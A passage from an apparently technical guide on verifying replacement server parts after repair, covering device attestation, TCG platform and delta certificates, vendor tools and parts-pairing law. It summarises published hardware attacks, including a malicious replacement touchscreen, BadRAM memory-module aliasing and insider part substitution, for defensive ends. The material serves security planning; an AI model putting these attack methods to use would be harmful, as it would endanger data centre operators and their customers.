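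DICE can't detect an attack that takes over the firmware after it has started, because the device has already taken the measurements. Restarting the device removes the attack only if the attacker hasn't saved a change to the firmware. If the attacker has saved one, the new measurement should show it.

Legitimate firmware updates change the keys too. The Trusted Computing Group expects a device's certificates to change whenever its firmware does. If staff record a spare's key and then update its firmware, the verifier may reject the correct part after the repair. Staff should load the approved firmware before they record the key, and note which key in the chain they recorded.

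The draft also distinguishes a device's initial identity, which the maker must certify during manufacturing, from a local identity, which someone else can certify later. An operator could give a spare a local certificate once it passes the arrival checks. The verifier could then require both certificates, and so reject a genuine part from outside the operator's stock.

### A genuine chip on an altered board

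A valid reply shows that a genuine chip answered the challenge. It doesn't show whether the board around the chip has been altered, whether this is the part the operator ordered, or where the part has been.

An NVIDIA GPU's private key is in the GPU chip, but a GPU board also has power circuits, connectors and many smaller chips. A repairer who moves a working GPU from a dead board to a new card, as some in China do, moves its key with it, so the GPU can give a valid reply from a board NVIDIA never made. An extra chip on the board can also pass the challenge and reply along unchanged, then interfere with other messages.

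Any genuine GPU of the right model gives a valid reply, whatever its history, so the verifier still needs the spares register to check whether the replacement is the one the operator ordered.

NVIDIA's description of attestation as confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended" is fair for the firmware and software that the GPU measures, but too broad for a whole replacement board.

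The result also depends on keys staying secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the secret seed from which AMD's Milan server processors derive their attestation key.

### A replacement screen that attacked the phone

A part doesn't need much access to do damage. *Shattered Trust* (Shwartz, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) examined what a malicious replacement touchscreen could do to an otherwise genuine phone. It assumed that the repairer was honest and only replaced the screen. An engineer who unknowingly fits an altered board from a parts depot would be in the same position.

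The researchers used a Huawei Nexus 6P with the manufacturer's normal software, freshly reset to its factory state. They connected a cheap, widely available control chip to the wires between the phone and the part of the screen that detects touches. The chip could read what the user typed and send about 60 false touches a second. The researchers point out that a factory could fit a chip like this inside a replacement screen.

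| What the screen did | Time | Display off? |
|---|---|---|
| Installed an app | 21 seconds | Yes |
| Took a photograph and emailed it | 14 seconds | Yes |
| Replaced a web address with a false one | Under 1 second | No |
| Recorded the unlock pattern and sent it out | 16 seconds | Yes |
| Took full control of the phone | 65 seconds | Yes |

The first four attacks didn't require a flaw in the phone's software because they used ordinary touches, which the phone accepted as the owner's. Taking full control did require one. The screen installed a harmless-looking app and then, when the phone restarted, sent data that the touchscreen's driver didn't handle safely. Google rated the flaw critical after the researchers reported it in February 2017.

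They also tried an LG G Pad 7.0, a tablet with a touch controller from a different maker. They crashed it by sending it too much data but didn't build a complete attack. They looked at three more phones with the same brand of controller as the Nexus and found similar flaws. The evidence is therefore strong for one phone and suggestive for others. It probably understates what a malicious server part could do, since a GPU or network card usually has direct access to the server's memory and a touchscreen doesn't.

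Attestation would have caught some versions of this attack. If the attacker had put the malicious code in the touch controller's own firmware, a good measurement of that firmware would have changed. But in the experiment the genuine controller stayed in place, with an extra chip on its wires. That chip could have forwarded a challenge to the genuine controller and returned its valid answer. Encrypting the connection with a key that only the genuine controller could use would make the attack much harder.

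Shwartz and colleagues instead proposed a hardware filter that would sit on the phone's main board, between the processor and the screen, and block suspicious messages. It would stay in place when somebody replaced the screen, and it wouldn't require changes to the processor or the screen. It could also catch bad firmware that an insider at the maker had signed, which attestation would accept.

The researchers didn't report building the filter, so we can't tell from their work how well it would perform. It could easily reject a message that is too long, such as the one that crashed the tablet. False touches would be harder to detect because they look like real ones. The filter might notice 60 touches a second, but an attacker could send them more slowly.

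A simple message filter would suit the slow connections between a server's management controller and parts such as power supplies, because the messages are short and follow a few patterns. Messages from a GPU are too fast and varied for such a filter. Most servers have a unit that limits which areas of memory a card like a GPU can read or write, and operators should turn it on.

### What each part can prove

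The table summarizes the main replacement parts. It uses NVIDIA's and HPE's products as examples, and other makers' products may differ.

| Part | Unique key? | Who certifies it | Checked by default? | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Yes, in recent NVIDIA data center models | NVIDIA | No, the operator has to request it | The rest of the board; past use |
| Network card | Yes, in recent NVIDIA models | NVIDIA | Not in HPE servers | The rest of the card; optical modules |
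| Drive | In some models | The drive's maker | Not in HPE servers | Wear; past use |
| Processor | Yes, in server models that support protected virtual machines | AMD or Intel | Normally only for protected virtual machines | The motherboard and memory |
| Memory module | No | Nobody | No | Almost everything, including its size |
| Management controller | In HPE servers, if the customer ordered it | HPE | No, the operator has to check it | The motherboard around it; past use |
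| Power supply | Usually not | Nobody | No | Almost everything |
| Cable | Usually not | Nobody | No | Almost everything |

NVIDIA's network products have a similar system to its GPUs. Version 5.0 of NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, BlueField-3 and the NVLink6 switch chip as supporting SPDM, but an operator can't assume that older cards do. BlueField-3 has its own management controller, and NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* explains how to request certificates and measurements through it. That lets an operator check the card without relying on the server's operating system.

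Drives are checked less consistently. According to HPE's *iLO and the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM)*, the management controller checks two kinds of part: cards in the server's expansion slots, and NVMe drives (fast solid-state drives) that connect directly to the processor. If a drive connects through a storage controller card, HPE's check can cover the card but not the drive. A drive that passes may still be worn out, and fraudsters have sold used Seagate drives as new.

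A server processor that supports protected virtual machines has a key that its maker certifies. The processor uses this key to sign reports, mainly for customers who want proof that the right software started inside a protected virtual machine. An operator that neither uses nor rents out such machines may never request a report, so it would have to set up a check specifically for repairs.

The management controller collects the evidence about other parts, so an altered controller could report that a fake network card passed. HPE can give the controller a permanent identity certificate at the factory, but only if the customer orders a particular option with the server. HPE sells a platform certificate the same way, as part of an option for servers with a TPM. An operator that didn't order these can add its own certificate to the controller later, but must first decide whether to trust the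 controller.

By default, HPE's controller creates and signs its own certificate for its web connection. The certificate helps encrypt the connection but doesn't prove who made the controller, because a counterfeit could do the same. HPE also lets an operator request signed measurements of the controller's firmware. The controller is usually on the motherboard, so replacing the motherboard also replaces the controller and requires changes to the verifier.

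HPE doesn't list power supplies or cables among the parts it checks. A plain copper cable has no chip that could hold a key. Many power supplies have a small processor with firmware, and optical modules often have a chip with a serial number, but neither is enough to identify the part reliably. *Shattered Trust* gives a reason not to ignore such parts just because they have a simple connection to the rest of the machine. For most of these parts, staff will have to rely on the supplier's records and physical inspection.

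### Whether the server makes the check

A part's ability to prove its identity is of little use if the server doesn't check it. HPE's component check is off by default because the company doesn't expect every part to support SPDM. With the check off, the server's list of checked components is empty, so an operator's script that only counts failures would find none and might report the server as healthy.

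When an operator turns the check on, the server can respond to a failure by stopping startup or by recording the failure and carrying on. The log includes a reason for the failure. For example, the part may not support SPDM, it may use an unsupported algorithm, or the controller may not have the maker's root certificate. But an unsupported part and a fake part both change the server's overall security status to "Risk". A server with one old, unsupported network card will always have that status, and staff will soon stop paying attention to it.

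There are signs that this already happens. In *DL325 Gen11 update always resets Component Integrity iLo setting* (2023), a customer on HPE's forum explains that their company turns the check on, set so that a failure doesn't stop the server, "just to make Security Dashboard warnings go away". The customer was complaining that two firmware updates had turned the check off again.

A repair may also turn off the GlobalComponentIntegrity setting. According to a reply in *toggling GlobalComponentIntegrity for iLO6 with Powershell* (2024), another thread on the forum, the setting switched off after a reset on HPE's Gen11 servers with the iLO 6 management controller. Almost every repair of a GPU, processor or memory module involves a reset, so if a server still behaves this way, the check could be off by the time staff look at the new part's result. Staff should confirm that the setting is on and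 that the new part is in the list before they accept a clean result.

Stopping the server on a failure is safer, but it has caused problems. BugZero, a site that collects vendors' bug notices, has a copy of an HPE notice about Gen11 servers that stopped with an SPDM failure while staff were installing a 2025 firmware package. Another notice there describes occasional SPDM failures when servers restarted often. HPE fixed both problems with new management controller firmware.

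These bugs make it harder to interpret a failure. If one restart in 1,000 causes a false alarm and one replacement part in 10,000 is a fake that the check would catch, about 10 in every 11 alarms after a repair would be false. Staff could restart the server and run the check again, since an occasional bug will probably disappear while a part without the right key will keep failing. They should keep the first result in the repair record even if the second check passes, because an altered part may behave differently from one restart to the next.

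For most operators, it makes sense to let the server start but have the verifier block it from real work until someone has explained the failure. Staff can then read the logs and don't have to treat every bug as an emergency.

### BadRAM and the memory module

A part that can't prove anything about itself can also undermine another part's proof. BadRAM, an attack that researchers made public in December 2024, used an altered memory module to undermine the proof for AMD's protected virtual machines.

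A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and cloud companies run many of them on one server. Whoever controls the server can normally read a customer's data in its memory. AMD's SEV-SNP is supposed to prevent this by encrypting each virtual machine's memory and stopping other software from writing to it. The processor also signs a report with a fingerprint of the software that the virtual machine started with, so the customer can check that nobody has changed that software.

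Every memory module has a small chip that stores its size, speed and serial number. When the server starts, it reads this chip to find out how to use the module. Nothing in the chip proves that the data is correct. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) used equipment costing about $10 to make a module report twice its real size.

The processor then used addresses for memory that didn't exist. The module ignored the extra part of each address, so two addresses led to the same place in its real memory. The processor blocked access through one address because the data there belonged to a protected virtual machine, but allowed access through the other, which it treated as ordinary memory.

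The researchers used this to defeat the signed report with only one altered module in the server. They started the customer's correct software, copied its encrypted fingerprint from memory and shut it down. Then they started a version with a back door and replaced its fingerprint with the old one. The processor signed a report that showed the correct software. In the test, the customer's side accepted the report and sent the key for unlocking its encrypted disk, and the back door passed that key to the attacker.

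The attack also requires administrator access to the server, so an altered module does nothing harmful by itself. The attack adds little risk for an operator that doesn't use protected virtual machines, because somebody with administrator access could usually read the memory anyway. It matters much more to a cloud company whose customers pay for protection from the company's own staff.

This attack is also hard to spot by looking at the part. Wilke (2025), in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, a dissertation that includes the full BadRAM paper, points out that somebody could alter a module in the supply chain without adding hardware or leaving physical traces, so the label, circuit board and x-ray would all look normal. At least two desktop modules that the team bought had no lock on the stored data, so software might have been able to change it without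 anyone touching the module. Those modules didn't fit the team's test servers.

Intel's newer systems resisted the attack. They check at startup whether two addresses lead to the same memory, and with altered modules they either failed to start or would not run protected software. On an older Intel design, the researchers could see where in memory a protected program was writing, but not what it wrote. Intel's results show that the attack can be prevented even though memory modules have no keys, because the processor can test the information a module reports.

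### AMD's fix and a later attack

AMD added a similar test as a fix for its third- and fourth-generation EPYC server processors, according to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*. New firmware checks for overlapping addresses when the server starts, and the processor's signed report now includes a flag showing that the test finished and found none. AMD also recommends memory modules that lock their stored data.

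Operators get part of the fix from the company that made the server. Supermicro, for example, put it in version 3.0 of the startup firmware for its H12 motherboards and version 3.1 for most of its H13 boards. A replacement motherboard stored since before the fix may therefore bring the problem back. Staff should update the board before the server returns to service, and the verifier should reject any report without the new flag. A verifier that checks only the signature and the software's fingerprint would still accept a report from an unfixed server.

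An operator can also test memory modules before they go into stock. The test should write a different value to every address across the module's full stated size, then read them all back. If two addresses share one location, the later value will have replaced the earlier one. The test also catches ordinary fraud, since Wilke reports that people have changed the same stored data to make counterfeit modules. Comparing serial numbers would be less useful, because the server reads the serial number from the chip that the attacker can rewrite.

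Giving memory modules their own keys would help with substitution more generally. *SecDDR* (2022) describes a design in which a chip on the module acts as its root of trust and sets up a protected connection with the processor. But this version of the design assumes that nobody has tampered with the module. Somebody who altered the module's wiring or added a malicious chip could still interfere with the data, so a genuine key would not prove that the module is safe, just as it would not for a GPU on an altered board.

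In 2025 the BadRAM researchers found a way around the fixes. According to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where several of them work, they built a small circuit board for less than €50 that sits between the processor and the memory. Their attack, Battering RAM, changes the signals while the server is running, so a test at startup can't rule it out. It worked on both Intel and AMD servers. The university says an attacker could get the necessary access through data center maintenance staff, among other ways.

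AMD replied in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it doesn't plan a fix, because SEV-SNP was never meant to stop this kind of physical attack. Whoever controls access to the server therefore has to deal with the problem. An escort could spot the extra circuit board, unlike an altered BadRAM module, either during the visit or later by comparing photographs of the memory slots taken before and after the repair.

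## Recording a replaced component in the machine's certificate

A GPU or network card may be able to prove something about itself, but not which other parts belong in the server. A verifier needs a list of the server's parts, and someone has to correct that list after every repair. In the Trusted Computing Group's standard, a platform certificate holds the list, and a delta platform certificate is a signed amendment to it.

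### What a platform certificate lists

Under version 1.1 of the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020), a platform certificate's central claim is that a specific machine contains a specific TPM. The certificate must name the machine's manufacturer, model and version, and refer to the certificate for the TPM's endorsement key. A verifier can then challenge the TPM to confirm that the certificate's component list belongs to the machine it is checking.

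The certificate's list of components is optional. It may include the serial numbers of the motherboard and other components, and the addresses of the network cards. NSA Cybersecurity's *Glossary*, written for a certificate tool that the US National Security Agency maintains, defines an entry as a component's class, manufacturer, model, serial number, revision and addresses, with an optional status and references to related certificates. A buyer who wants to check repairs this way should ask which components the manufacturer lists, because a valid certificate may not list any.

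The certificate describes the machine as it left the factory, and the Trusted Computing Group doesn't expect it to expire during the machine's normal life. When somebody replaces a listed part, the certificate remains valid but is no longer accurate. A delta certificate records the change. It identifies the certificate it amends and contains only what was added, modified or removed. Each later repair gets its own delta certificate, which amends the previous one, so a server with five recorded repairs has a chain of six certificates.

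### A network card is replaced

Suppose a server leaves the factory with a network card whose serial number is NC-1041, and the card fails in the server's third year. The operator has a tested spare of the same model in its register, NC-2087, and the work order tells the engineer to fit it. Afterwards, the operator's signing service, a program that holds the operator's private key, issues this delta:

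| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Certificate it amends | The factory certificate |
| Server's manufacturer, model, version and serial number | Same as in the factory certificate |
| Component removed | Network card NC-1041 and its network address |
| Component added | Network card NC-2087 and its network address |
| End of validity | Same date as the factory certificate |
| Issuer and signature | The operator's signing service |

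The delta leaves out the processors, memory and GPUs, because nobody has changed them.

The verifier starts by challenging the TPM, which shows that it has the right server. It checks the signatures on both certificates, confirms that it trusts both issuers, and makes sure that the delta amends this factory certificate and no other. Then it works out what the server should contain. If E₀ is the factory list, R is the set of removed components and A is the set of added ones, the new list is

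E₁ = (E₀ \ R) ∪ A

E₁ is the old list with NC-1041 removed and NC-2087 added. After another repair, the verifier applies the next delta to E₁ in the same way.

Finally, the verifier collects the server's actual inventory, M, and accepts the server only if M and E₁ are the same. If they differ, staff can tell which part to look at, because a part only in E₁ is missing and a part only in M is unexpected.

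### When the delta is missing or false

The same comparison gives these results when something goes wrong. NC-3350 is a card that a dishonest engineer has brought along.

| What happened | Verifier expects | Server reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right card, correct delta | NC-2087 | NC-2087 | Match |
| Right card, no delta | NC-1041 | NC-2087 | Mismatch |
| Engineer's card, delta taken from the work order | NC-2087 | NC-3350 | Mismatch |
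| Engineer's card, delta issued to suit it | NC-3350 | NC-3350 | Match |
| Engineer's card with the old card's number, no delta | NC-1041 | NC-1041 | Match |
| Engineer's card with the old card's number, correct delta | NC-2087 | NC-1041 | Mismatch |
| Engineer's card with the spare's number, correct delta | NC-2087 | NC-2087 | Match |

A missing delta causes a false alarm. An operator that replaces 3,000 GPUs a year and forgets 1% of the deltas would have about 30 false alarms a year, which staff could easily investigate. But staff may learn to clear the alarm by issuing a delta. Diamond and colleagues mention creating one as a possible response to a failed check, to record an authorized change. That is fine once staff know why the check failed, but otherwise they may approve a card that nobody can account for.

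If the engineer can sign deltas, or can get the signing service to sign one by claiming that the spare was dead and a different card went in, the verifier will accept NC-3350 because every signature is valid and all the numbers match. The evidence of the substitution is in the spares register, where NC-3350 doesn't appear and NC-2087 is either still in stock or unaccounted for. The signing service should reject any serial number that the storeroom didn't issue for that ticket, and a second person should approve any change of spare.

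Copying a serial number is harder to stop. The server usually reads the number from the card's memory, so a substituted card can report whatever number somebody has stored there. If it reports NC-1041, the server appears never to have been repaired. An operator can catch this by issuing a delta for every replacement on a work order, even if the inventory has not changed, because the verifier will then check for NC-2087.

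An engineer who has read the work order can give the substituted card the number NC-2087 so that the lists agree. The verifier can tell the two cards apart if the genuine one holds a key that the engineer can't copy. The Seagate drives that Diamond and colleagues tested had certificates containing their serial numbers, and each drive signed a fresh challenge. A forged drive with the right serial number couldn't produce that signature. For a network card that supports SPDM, the delta could refer to the card's own certificate, and the verifier could require the card to sign a challenge in the same way.

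Deltas also make it possible to cheat by withholding one. If somebody refits the old card and gives the verifier only the factory certificate, the two match, and nothing in that certificate shows that an amendment exists. The operator should therefore keep the latest chain in its own system rather than rely on the machine's copy. The Dell and HP laptops that Diamond and colleagues tested stored the certificate on their own drives, so the certificate could also be lost if the drive failed.

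### What version 1.1 requires of the issuer

Version 1.1 allows "any authorized entity" that changes a machine to issue a delta, and names system integrators and resellers as typical examples. The issuer must verify that the delta adequately represents the changes and amends the right certificate. The Trusted Computing Group doesn't prescribe how to verify this, so one issuer might open the server and scan the card while another compares two lines in a database.

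The issuer doesn't have to establish where the new card has been. Whoever signs a delta for NC-2087 therefore vouches only for the card's presence in the server, not for the card itself.

The issuer must not contradict the manufacturer's security claims about the machine. It also can't use a delta certificate to record a new TPM, because the whole chain depends on the old TPM.

The profile describes the component list as containing properties "that are not security related", even though an operator may use the list to detect substituted parts. This description fits the profile's main purpose, which is to tie a machine to its TPM, because the TPM has a key and a serial number is only text. Under version 1.1, the issuer of an original certificate is not to sign it unless satisfied that the named TPM is in the machine, but given this classification, a manufacturer could reasonably take less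 care over the serial number of a network card. An operator that relies on these numbers should ask how the factory collects and checks them.

### Versions 2.0 and 2.1

The Trusted Computing Group published version 2.0 of its platform certificate specification on July 29, 2024 and version 2.1 on January 27, 2026. According to the group's summary of version 2.1, a platform certificate now asserts that a machine contains its roots of trust and "a specific set of components". In version 1.1, the central claim covered the TPM and the basic startup parts that work with it. The group also links the component list to demands for a hardware bill of materials, a full list of what is in a product. Components have become more prominent, but the group still writes that a certificate "can" contain the list.

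The root of trust can now be either a TPM or DICE. DICE suits replacement parts because a network card is much more likely to have it than its own TPM.

Version 2.1 also uses several registries of component types, which let the issuer record how it collected the information. This matters because if the factory took a card's serial number from the server's startup firmware and the verifier reads it from the card itself, a difference in format could look like a substitution. The registries cover startup firmware, storage devices and PCIe, the connection that most GPUs and network cards use.

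NSA Cybersecurity's *Which Spec Version?* explains that the 2.x versions of the specification describe components through "traits", which are facts with a stated type. It treats 2.0 and 2.1 as one family because they share the same format for this data, so the new format dates from 2024.

NSA Cybersecurity's *Profile Matrix* lists a third kind of certificate for version 2.1, called a "rebase", alongside the original and the delta. The name suggests a fresh list that replaces an original and its accumulated deltas, which would be useful for a server with a long repair history. An operator that uses one should still keep the old certificates, since it may need to know which machines used to contain a suspect part. The tool also supports a signature method for version 2.1 that is designed to resist quantum computers, which is useful because a certificate should last as long as the server.

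The Trusted Computing Group now states explicitly who may approve a repair. Any entity can issue a platform certificate, and the verifier decides which issuers to trust under a policy that can come from whoever relies on the result. A delta certificate signed by an unknown repair shop is therefore valid in form, but it has no effect on a verifier whose policy doesn't include that shop.

### The NSA's tools and the NIST trials

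The NSA publishes two free tools for working with these certificates. PACCOR creates, signs and checks them, and HIRS (Host Integrity at Runtime and Start-up) checks a machine's components against the manufacturers, models and serial numbers listed in its certificate. The tool has supported deltas since HIRS 1.1, according to *Attestation Certificate Authority (ACA) and TPM Provisioning*, the project's main page. The NSA describes HIRS as a proof of concept for testing and development, so operators can use it to learn how the checks work but shouldn't rely on it to run a data center.

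The NSA recommends version 2.1 certificates for new work with PACCOR, but the HIRS project's main page lists support for version 2.0 as still in development. An operator that follows the recommendation may therefore produce certificates that HIRS can't yet check. NSA Cybersecurity's *paccor* gives version 1.1 as the tool's default, which is safer for anyone using both tools. PACCOR can convert component data between versions, but some 2.x details have no exact equivalent in the older formats, so a fleet with mixed certificate versions may lose information.

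NIST used HIRS in the trials behind Diamond and colleagues' guide, NIST SP 1800-34. The team recognized that replacing a broken component would make later checks fail, because the machine would no longer match its factory list. In the first phase, which covered laptops, they generated a whole new certificate and registered the machine again, and in the second phase they used deltas. According to the guide, the manufacturer issues the original certificate, but the organization that owns the machine generally issues the delta.

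The team also tested whether the system would detect a swapped component, without physically swapping one. For laptops in Intel's program, they gave the checking software the component file for a different machine, and then the wrong platform certificate. For HIRS, they changed the simulated hardware of a virtual machine. The software detected all three mismatches, which is good evidence that the comparison works when the numbers differ. None of the tests used a part with a copied serial number, and the team notes that the project wasn't a red-team exercise, in which testers act as attackers.

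### Dell, Intel and HPE

Manufacturers differ in what they do after a repair. Dell's Secured Component Verification creates a certificate during assembly and ties it to keys in the server's management controller. A Dell program later compares the server with the certificate and reports any swapped or missing part as a mismatch.

In a guide for an earlier generation of management controllers, Dell told customers that the system "does not include VAR or Part Replacement scenarios" (a VAR is a reseller that modifies machines). Dell repeated this in its May 2023 guide for versions 1.5 to 1.8. A customer who ran the program after a repair could therefore expect it to report a good new part as a mismatch.

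This fits the product's purpose. *Dell Technologies Secured Component Verification* (2021), a review by the security company NCC Group, describes the system as "last-leg assurance" between the Dell factory and delivery to the customer. NCC Group expected that assurance to grow as more component makers added strong attestation to their parts, which would also help against copied serial numbers.

Diamond and colleagues' guide, published five months before Dell's, gives a different account. It describes Dell technicians using special tools in the field to produce a new list, which Dell then signs with the same highly protected authority that signed the original. Both accounts may be right. Dell supplied its equipment to NIST as part of a pilot program, so its technicians could have had a tool that the standard product didn't yet support for customers.

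Dell has since released a 2.x series. Its *Secured Component Verification (SCV)* manuals page lists a user's guide updated on June 15, 2026 and release notes for version 2.8.0 from the same month. Buyers shouldn't assume the 2023 exclusion is still Dell's position, and should get written confirmation of what happens to the certificate after a repair, including one by their own staff. In *How to Get Support for Secured Component Verification*, an article that seems to be about PCs, Dell declines to provide technical support for components added or changed after the machine leaves the factory.

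Intel's Transparent Supply Chain program handles the change through a website. After a repair, the customer's administrator uploads the machine's new configuration, Intel generates new signed files, and the administrator downloads them. Diamond and colleagues did this successfully with laptops built by Lenovo and HP Inc.

HPE offers an open-source program that compares a server with the certificate HPE issued at the factory. Diamond and colleagues give three examples of post-repair updates, none involving HPE, so HPE customers should ask the same question as Dell customers.

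### Who should approve a replacement

Only the manufacturer knows which serial numbers it made, and it may also know who bought them. It already protects a signing key that customers trust. A company that rents GPUs from a cloud provider might also prefer the manufacturer's signature to the provider's, because the provider has an interest in declaring its own machines sound.

The new component list comes from the customer's administrator in the Intel process and from a technician's tool in the Dell process that NIST saw. Unless the manufacturer compares the new serial number with its own sales and repair records, its signature shows only that it received the list from an authorized person. A working server will also fail its check if the manufacturer, for commercial reasons, refuses to sign for a competitor's part or stops supporting an old model.

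The owner knows which spare it issued for which ticket and who fitted it. The owner also suffers most of the damage if the part is bad, so it has good reason to be careful. But an owner's signature gives little protection against a dishonest employee who controls both the register and the signing service, and outsiders have no particular reason to trust that signature.

An independent repairer knows best what went into the machine and may be the only company willing to repair a server whose warranty has run out. But if it signs the delta alone, it is vouching for its own work, and every small repair company whose key the verifier trusts adds another key that somebody could steal.

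For ordinary parts such as network cards, drives and memory modules, the owner should issue the delta. The repairer, whether independent or from the manufacturer, can sign a separate statement of what it fitted, and the signing service can refuse to sign the delta unless that statement matches the work order. The manufacturer helps most by confirming the part's serial number and key before the repair. With this arrangement, a false delta requires at least two people to lie or two keys to leak, and an independent repairer can still do the work.

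### Apple, Oregon and parts pairing

Phone makers and repairers have argued about the same question for years, under the name of parts pairing. A paired phone detects a replaced part and may show a warning or turn off features until the manufacturer's software approves the new one. iPhone owners have lost features such as automatic screen color adjustment after independent repairs, even when the new screen was genuine and came from another iPhone.

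Security is a good reason for pairing. A fingerprint or face sensor helps decide who can unlock the phone, so a malicious replacement could be serious, and Shwartz and colleagues showed that even a touchscreen can be used to attack the phone it is attached to. Pairing also makes stolen phones less valuable for parts. When Apple announced in April 2024 that it would allow used genuine parts in repairs of some newer iPhones, it also said it would restrict the calibration of parts from phones whose owners had locked them or reported them lost. This restriction addresses a part's concealed history, which can't be learned from the part's own key.

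The case for repair is also strong. A genuine used battery or screen from a phone that its owner sold legally is not dangerous just because Apple hasn't approved it. If only the manufacturer can approve parts, it can set the price of repairs, favor its own technicians and decide when a device is too old to fix. Owners then throw away devices that needed only a cheap part. If every independent repair triggers a warning, people also learn to ignore warnings, including the rare one that matters.

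Oregon largely took the repairers' side. Its Senate Bill 1596, which Governor Tina Kotek signed in March 2024, bars makers of newer consumer electronics from using pairing to block owners or independent repairers from installing a working part, even one the maker hasn't approved. Manufacturers also can't use pairing to reduce a device's performance or to show misleading warnings about unidentified parts. Apple opposed these provisions, arguing that they would force manufacturers to accept parts of unknown origin. The law restricts how manufacturers use information about parts more than it restricts collecting it, so it seems to allow an accurate record of replaced parts.

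The law covers products generally used for personal or household purposes, so it doesn't give a data center operator any rights over its servers. But an operator that runs its own verifier can set the policy for accepting parts, unlike a phone owner, who can't change the policy that decides whether Apple's software accepts a screen. The operator can choose whose signatures count, require the manufacturer's approval for a few sensitive parts, and approve the rest itself. It loses that choice if the firmware won't start the server with a part the manufacturer hasn't approved. Before buying, an operator should ask whether the firmware blocks unapproved parts and whether the operator can add its own key to the list of approvers.

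## Enrolling a new motherboard, processor or security chip

When a technician replaces a network card, the server keeps the TPM already enrolled with the verifier, so the TPM can confirm which server the new card is in. A new motherboard usually brings a new TPM, management controller and startup firmware, so the verifier has to evaluate the replacement using evidence that the replacement itself supplies.

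The technician normally moves the processors, memory, drives and GPUs to the new motherboard, and the verifier may already know the keys of several of these parts. If all eight GPUs in a repaired server answer a challenge with the keys on record, the new board is very probably in the right server. This doesn't show that the board is the one the manufacturer sent, because an altered board could also relay the challenge to the GPUs.

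### Why a new TPM needs a new certificate

A delta certificate can't record a new TPM, so under version 1.1 of the platform certificate profile the machine needs a new base certificate. The Trusted Computing Group applies the same rule when a repair replaces the TPM's endorsement key or the certificate for that key.

The new certificate replaces the old one and all its deltas, so it has to include the changes from earlier repairs. If the issuer copies the component list from the factory certificate, the new certificate will list parts that technicians have already removed. The issuer should start from the last list the verifier accepted, then update the entries for the motherboard, the TPM and anything else the technician replaced during this repair.

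The Trusted Computing Group names a TPM replacement as a reason for the manufacturer to revoke the old certificate, but doesn't require the manufacturer to do so. Until somebody revokes it, the certificate still matches the removed board, and a person who repaired that board could use both to impersonate the server. The operator's verifier should therefore refuse the old TPM even if the manufacturer doesn't revoke the certificate.

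It is less clear what version 2.1 allows. The Trusted Computing Group's summary describes a machine with "one or more" roots of trust, so a repair could replace one and leave another in place, but the summary doesn't address whether a delta could record that change. The "rebase" certificate in NSA Cybersecurity's matrix sounds suitable for a new TPM, but the matrix doesn't define what a rebase may change. Under either version, an operator should plan for a new base certificate unless the manufacturer confirms in writing that one isn't needed.

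An operator that skips the platform certificate needs another record of which TPM belongs in which machine. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) covers how to prove that a key is in a genuine TPM. It explicitly leaves out how to check that the TPM is the expected one in the expected device, and refers readers to platform certificates for that.

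### VMware's procedure

VMware, now part of Broadcom, makes ESXi, which runs virtual machines on a server, and vCenter, which manages many ESXi servers. vCenter stores the endorsement key of each server's TPM. After a motherboard replacement, the stored key no longer matches the server's TPM, so vCenter raises an alarm and the server fails attestation. The server may also stop during startup with a purple screen reporting a security violation, according to Broadcom's *ESXi PSOD "Security violation" and TPM Endorsement Key mismatch after motherboard replacement*.

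Broadcom blames the purple screen on the old key in vCenter's database, but VMware's *vSphere Security* gives a more convincing explanation. Since version 7.0 Update 2, ESXi has encrypted its saved settings with a key that it keeps in the TPM, if the server has one. A new TPM doesn't have that key, so the server can't read its own settings and won't start until somebody types in a recovery key. Broadcom's procedure fits this explanation, because the administrator starts the server with the recovery key before changing anything in vCenter:

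1. Before the repair, the administrator copies the 96-digit recovery key from the server.
2. After the repair, the administrator starts the server and types in the recovery key.
3. The administrator stops vCenter's main service, deletes the server's endorsement key and attestation key from the database, and starts the service again.
4. The administrator disconnects the server from vCenter and reconnects it, and vCenter records the new endorsement key.
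5. The administrator runs a command that locks the server's settings to the new TPM.

Broadcom describes the fourth step as letting vCenter "learn" the new key, which is trust on first use. Broadcom's *Error*, an article about the same alarm in vCenter versions 7 to 9, gives some customers a shorter method, which is to remove the server from vCenter and add it again. If an alarm remains after the database method, the administrator can reset it to green by hand. Neither article tells the administrator to compare the new key with anything from the board's supplier.

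vCenter does make some checks when the server reconnects. It asks the TPM for an attestation key, which will sign later reports, and confirms that a known and trusted company made the TPM. An endorsement key can usually only decrypt, so TPMs normally prove they hold it in a roundabout way. The verifier encrypts a random secret so that the TPM will release it only if the endorsement key and the attestation key are in the same chip. The right answer ties the attestation key to the endorsement key, and the TPM maker's certificate ties the endorsement key to the maker. vCenter then examines a signed report of the software the server started.

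A fake TPM or an altered copy of ESXi should fail these checks. A genuine TPM from an accepted maker passes, even on a board that the engineer brought along. VMware acknowledged this limit when it introduced the feature, telling customers in *vSphere 6.7* to seek assurance about hardware and firmware from their server and processor makers. In version 6.7, virtual machines also kept running on a server that had failed attestation, so a failure was only a warning.

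### Innocent alarms and exposed recovery keys

A changed key doesn't prove that anybody replaced a board. Lam (2023), in *Clearing TPM alarms after replacing TPM chip or resetting TPM keys*, got the same alarm in a test lab after resetting the TPM's keys from the startup menu. An ordinary reset should leave the endorsement key unchanged, but TPMs also have a command that changes the secret from which that key is derived, and Lam doesn't specify which kind of reset the menu performed.

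Resetting a TPM can change its endorsement key, so a dishonest engineer could explain a swapped board by claiming to have reset the TPM. The TPM maker's certificate may help staff check this claim. If a reset changed the key, the maker's original certificate will no longer match it, whereas a different TPM normally comes with its own matching certificate.

Several people who replied to Lam wanted an easier procedure. Removing a server from vCenter can mean moving many terabytes of data off it first, and one reader thought an administrator should only have to acknowledge the new key. That would save a lot of work but make it easier to accept the wrong board. Vcenter would be much safer if it required the expected key and rejected any other.

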